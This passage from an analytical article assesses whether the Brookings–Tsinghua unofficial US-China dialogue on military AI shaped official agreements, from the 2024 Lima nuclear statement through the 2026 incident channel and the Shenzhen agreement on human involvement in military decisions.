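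The members who still work for the state may matter more. An employee of the National Defense University in Washington, or of a PLA university, can tell colleagues what happened at a round without changing jobs. This is probably the most direct way for the dialogue's work to reach either defense establishment, but neither host has described anyone doing it.

Information can also pass from governments to the dialogue. A session at round 10 covered the official talks held in Geneva the month before. Edelman said on the podcast that Chinese contacts were among those who had told the Americans they were worried about AI and biological weapons. That would be useful to a US official preparing for talks, even if the experts had agreed on nothing.

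### Advice before official talks

Both teams published advice in April 2024, shortly before the Geneva meeting. Xiao and Zhu thought that specific talks on military AI were unlikely, partly because of the coming US presidential election. They suggested that unofficial dialogues could meanwhile work on definitions, the legal basis for cooperation and norms for strategic stability, which the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was already doing.

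The same thing happened in 2026, after Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks. Edelman and Xiao described the dialogue together at a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. On the podcast recorded there, Hass argued that the two presidents had created an expectation of progress by announcing the talks when they knew they would meet again in September. He wanted officials to agree on an agenda first, and he thought AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing subjects.

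On September 3, Xiao (2026) gave more detailed advice in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* and criticized both governments. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of it.

She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. She suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and letting them grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

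Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials outside the dialogue also supported the talks, because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it could make Beijing more careful about whom it sends.

### The official record

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
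| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree to open official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials meet for the first time, and do not meet again under Biden |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to open a new official dialogue |
| September 20, 2026 | New York | Senior officials discuss trade and AI |
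| September 23–25, 2026 | Washington | The two governments agree on a further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Shenzhen | By the American account, Trump and Xi agree that people must be involved in major military action |

One CISS text dates the Lima statement to December 2024. November is correct, and Kahl gave that month at the webinar.

The new official dialogue has met at least once. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York on September 20 that Bessent called successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said four days later the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during their latest trade consultations in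 the United States.

Xi's state visit followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would establish an AI dialogue, hold its next round in November and set up a communication channel for incidents. If Kelly, Mishra and Murphy meant that the summit produced nothing on AI, they were too negative. Both governments published these commitments, which fall well short of a treaty.

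The White House called the new dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Experts normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a reader of only the American text might think the incident channel excluded an ordinary targeting program. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had spent years on differences of this kind.

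It is less clear whether officials held the further exchange due in November. Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the official dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, but as of early December there seems to be no public confirmation of a separate session on AI.

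### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave two versions of it. One was that people should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes, and the other was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not.

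Both versions go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither settles what counts as human involvement. An American official could say that the crew launching the radar munition was involved, while a Chinese official who followed the CISS glossary might disagree. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

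The teams had reported agreement on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons six years earlier, but this is poor evidence that they influenced the presidents. The Pentagon already had a policy on human judgment over the use of force, and in a speech that July, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

### Did the governments take the advice?

Xiao's September article offers a better test because she made specific proposals shortly before the governments acted.

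| Xiao's advice on September 3 | What had happened by November 20 |
|---|---|
| Set up emergency contact points for AI incidents | The governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents |
| Work toward common expectations for testing models before release | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods |
| Consider voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations | The September announcement contained no such list |
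| Avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting | Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting |

The first two rows look encouraging, but many people had suggested the same measures. Qi and Kyle Chan had each proposed an incident channel, and US officials had announced plans for one before the September summit. Xiao may have strengthened a case that officials already accepted, but she could hardly have originated it, since her proposal came two and a half weeks before the New York talks.

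The last row concerns Xiao's argument that progress would be easier if governments held off on restrictions immediately before a meeting. Washington did the opposite, and the presidents still reached an agreement, according to Bessent. This suggests restrictions are less of an obstacle to short political statements than Xiao feared. Her advice may still be right for detailed technical cooperation, which requires experts to share information over a longer time.

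### The claim about Lima

The most important influence the organizers claim is on the Lima statement by Biden and Xi. In April 2024, Brookings reported that both teams thought people should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, the two leaders endorsed almost the same principle.

At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Kahl described the teams' agreement and said they were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Meserole had hoped that norms would form between the two countries and then spread, and he said there was now "some evidence" that this theory was credible.

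Forrest went much further and credited the glossary with the presidents' agreement. This is the least convincing version of the claim. The teams published their glossaries on August 30, 2024, only 11 weeks before the Lima meeting, and Brookings had reported their agreement on nuclear decisions four months before that. The teams' definitions of human control also differ, so the glossaries did not give the presidents a common one.

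The idea had other sources. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Officials could also have raised the subject in Geneva or in other meetings before Lima, and at least one other unofficial group was discussing military AI with Chinese experts.

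Washington therefore did not need the dialogue to suggest the principle. If the dialogue helped, it was most likely by making Beijing more willing to agree, which is harder to explain. Chinese experts had already accepted the idea in private talks with Americans. If CISS reported this, officials in Beijing would have known that well-connected Chinese specialists saw no danger in it. The statement also committed China to little, since it did not restrict the number of weapons or require inspections.

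No public document appears to trace the statement to the dialogue, even on the Chinese side. When Xiao listed the project's main work at the webinar, she did not mention Lima, and neither did Dong or Lu. The claims of a link at that event came from the American team and its funder. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu had written that official talks on military AI were unlikely in the near future. They were discussing the Geneva agenda, not a summit, but they don't seem to have known that a statement on nuclear weapons was coming.

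The lack of a documented link between the dialogue and government policy is only weak evidence that the dialogue had no influence, because an official who borrowed an idea from unofficial talks would have little reason to say so. Still, the organizers can't expect outsiders to accept that it had influence based on the order of events alone. The dialogue plausibly made the Lima statement a little easier to reach, but the evidence doesn't show that the presidents would have failed to agree without it.

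### The Geneva talks as a test

The Geneva meeting in May 2024 is evidence to the contrary. The teams had held nine rounds by then and, according to Xiao and Zhu, had been reporting to their governments. If those reports had informed the officials who prepared for Geneva, each delegation should have known roughly what the other wanted to discuss.

The two delegations arrived with mismatched expectations. Hass, criticizing the Biden administration, called the effort "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared." His description also counts against the idea that years of unofficial talks had prepared the two sides.

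In fairness to the dialogue, only officials can settle an official agenda, and no group of professors could have made them do it. The reports may also have gone to specialists who had no part in planning the meeting. If so, the information still did not reach the people who needed it.

Preparation seems to have been better in 2026. Bessent and He met three days before Xi's state visit began, and the two governments then announced nearly identical commitments. Hass had recommended something close to this in July, but governments usually prepare for state visits this way, so it is not evidence that anyone was following his advice.

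The new arrangement may make the dialogue's contacts less useful. China has placed the official AI talks within its trade consultations with the United States, and Bessent has been the main American spokesman for them. The dialogue's best-known members come from defense and foreign policy, so they may know whom to call about a drone incident but have no contacts at the Treasury.

### Access or ideas?

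Skeptics of Track II doubt that people outside government can advance talks between governments. An American skeptic of this dialogue might also suspect that Chinese experts with ties to the state or the PLA repeat official positions while the Americans offer their own opinions. A Chinese skeptic could reply that a team led by a former Biden official can offer little insight into what Trump will do. Both objections have some merit, though an expert who repeats an official position can still explain the reasons behind it.

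Edelman replied that Track II offers ideas rather than access. His comparison with the United Nations group on cybersecurity is a little generous to the dialogue, because governments nominate the members of such UN groups and the groups report to the General Assembly, so their conclusions have a formal route to officials.

The promise of better ideas is a good reason to hold the dialogue, but it is hard to fulfil because the ideas must be new to the governments. The principle in the Lima statement wasn't, at least on the American side. The proposals for an incident channel have a better chance because they cover details the governments have yet to make public, such as what a warning should contain and how the other side can check that it is genuine. If the two governments eventually publish procedures that resemble Qi's short template or Kahl's methods for verifying messages, the dialogue's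 influence will be much easier to trace than it was after Lima.
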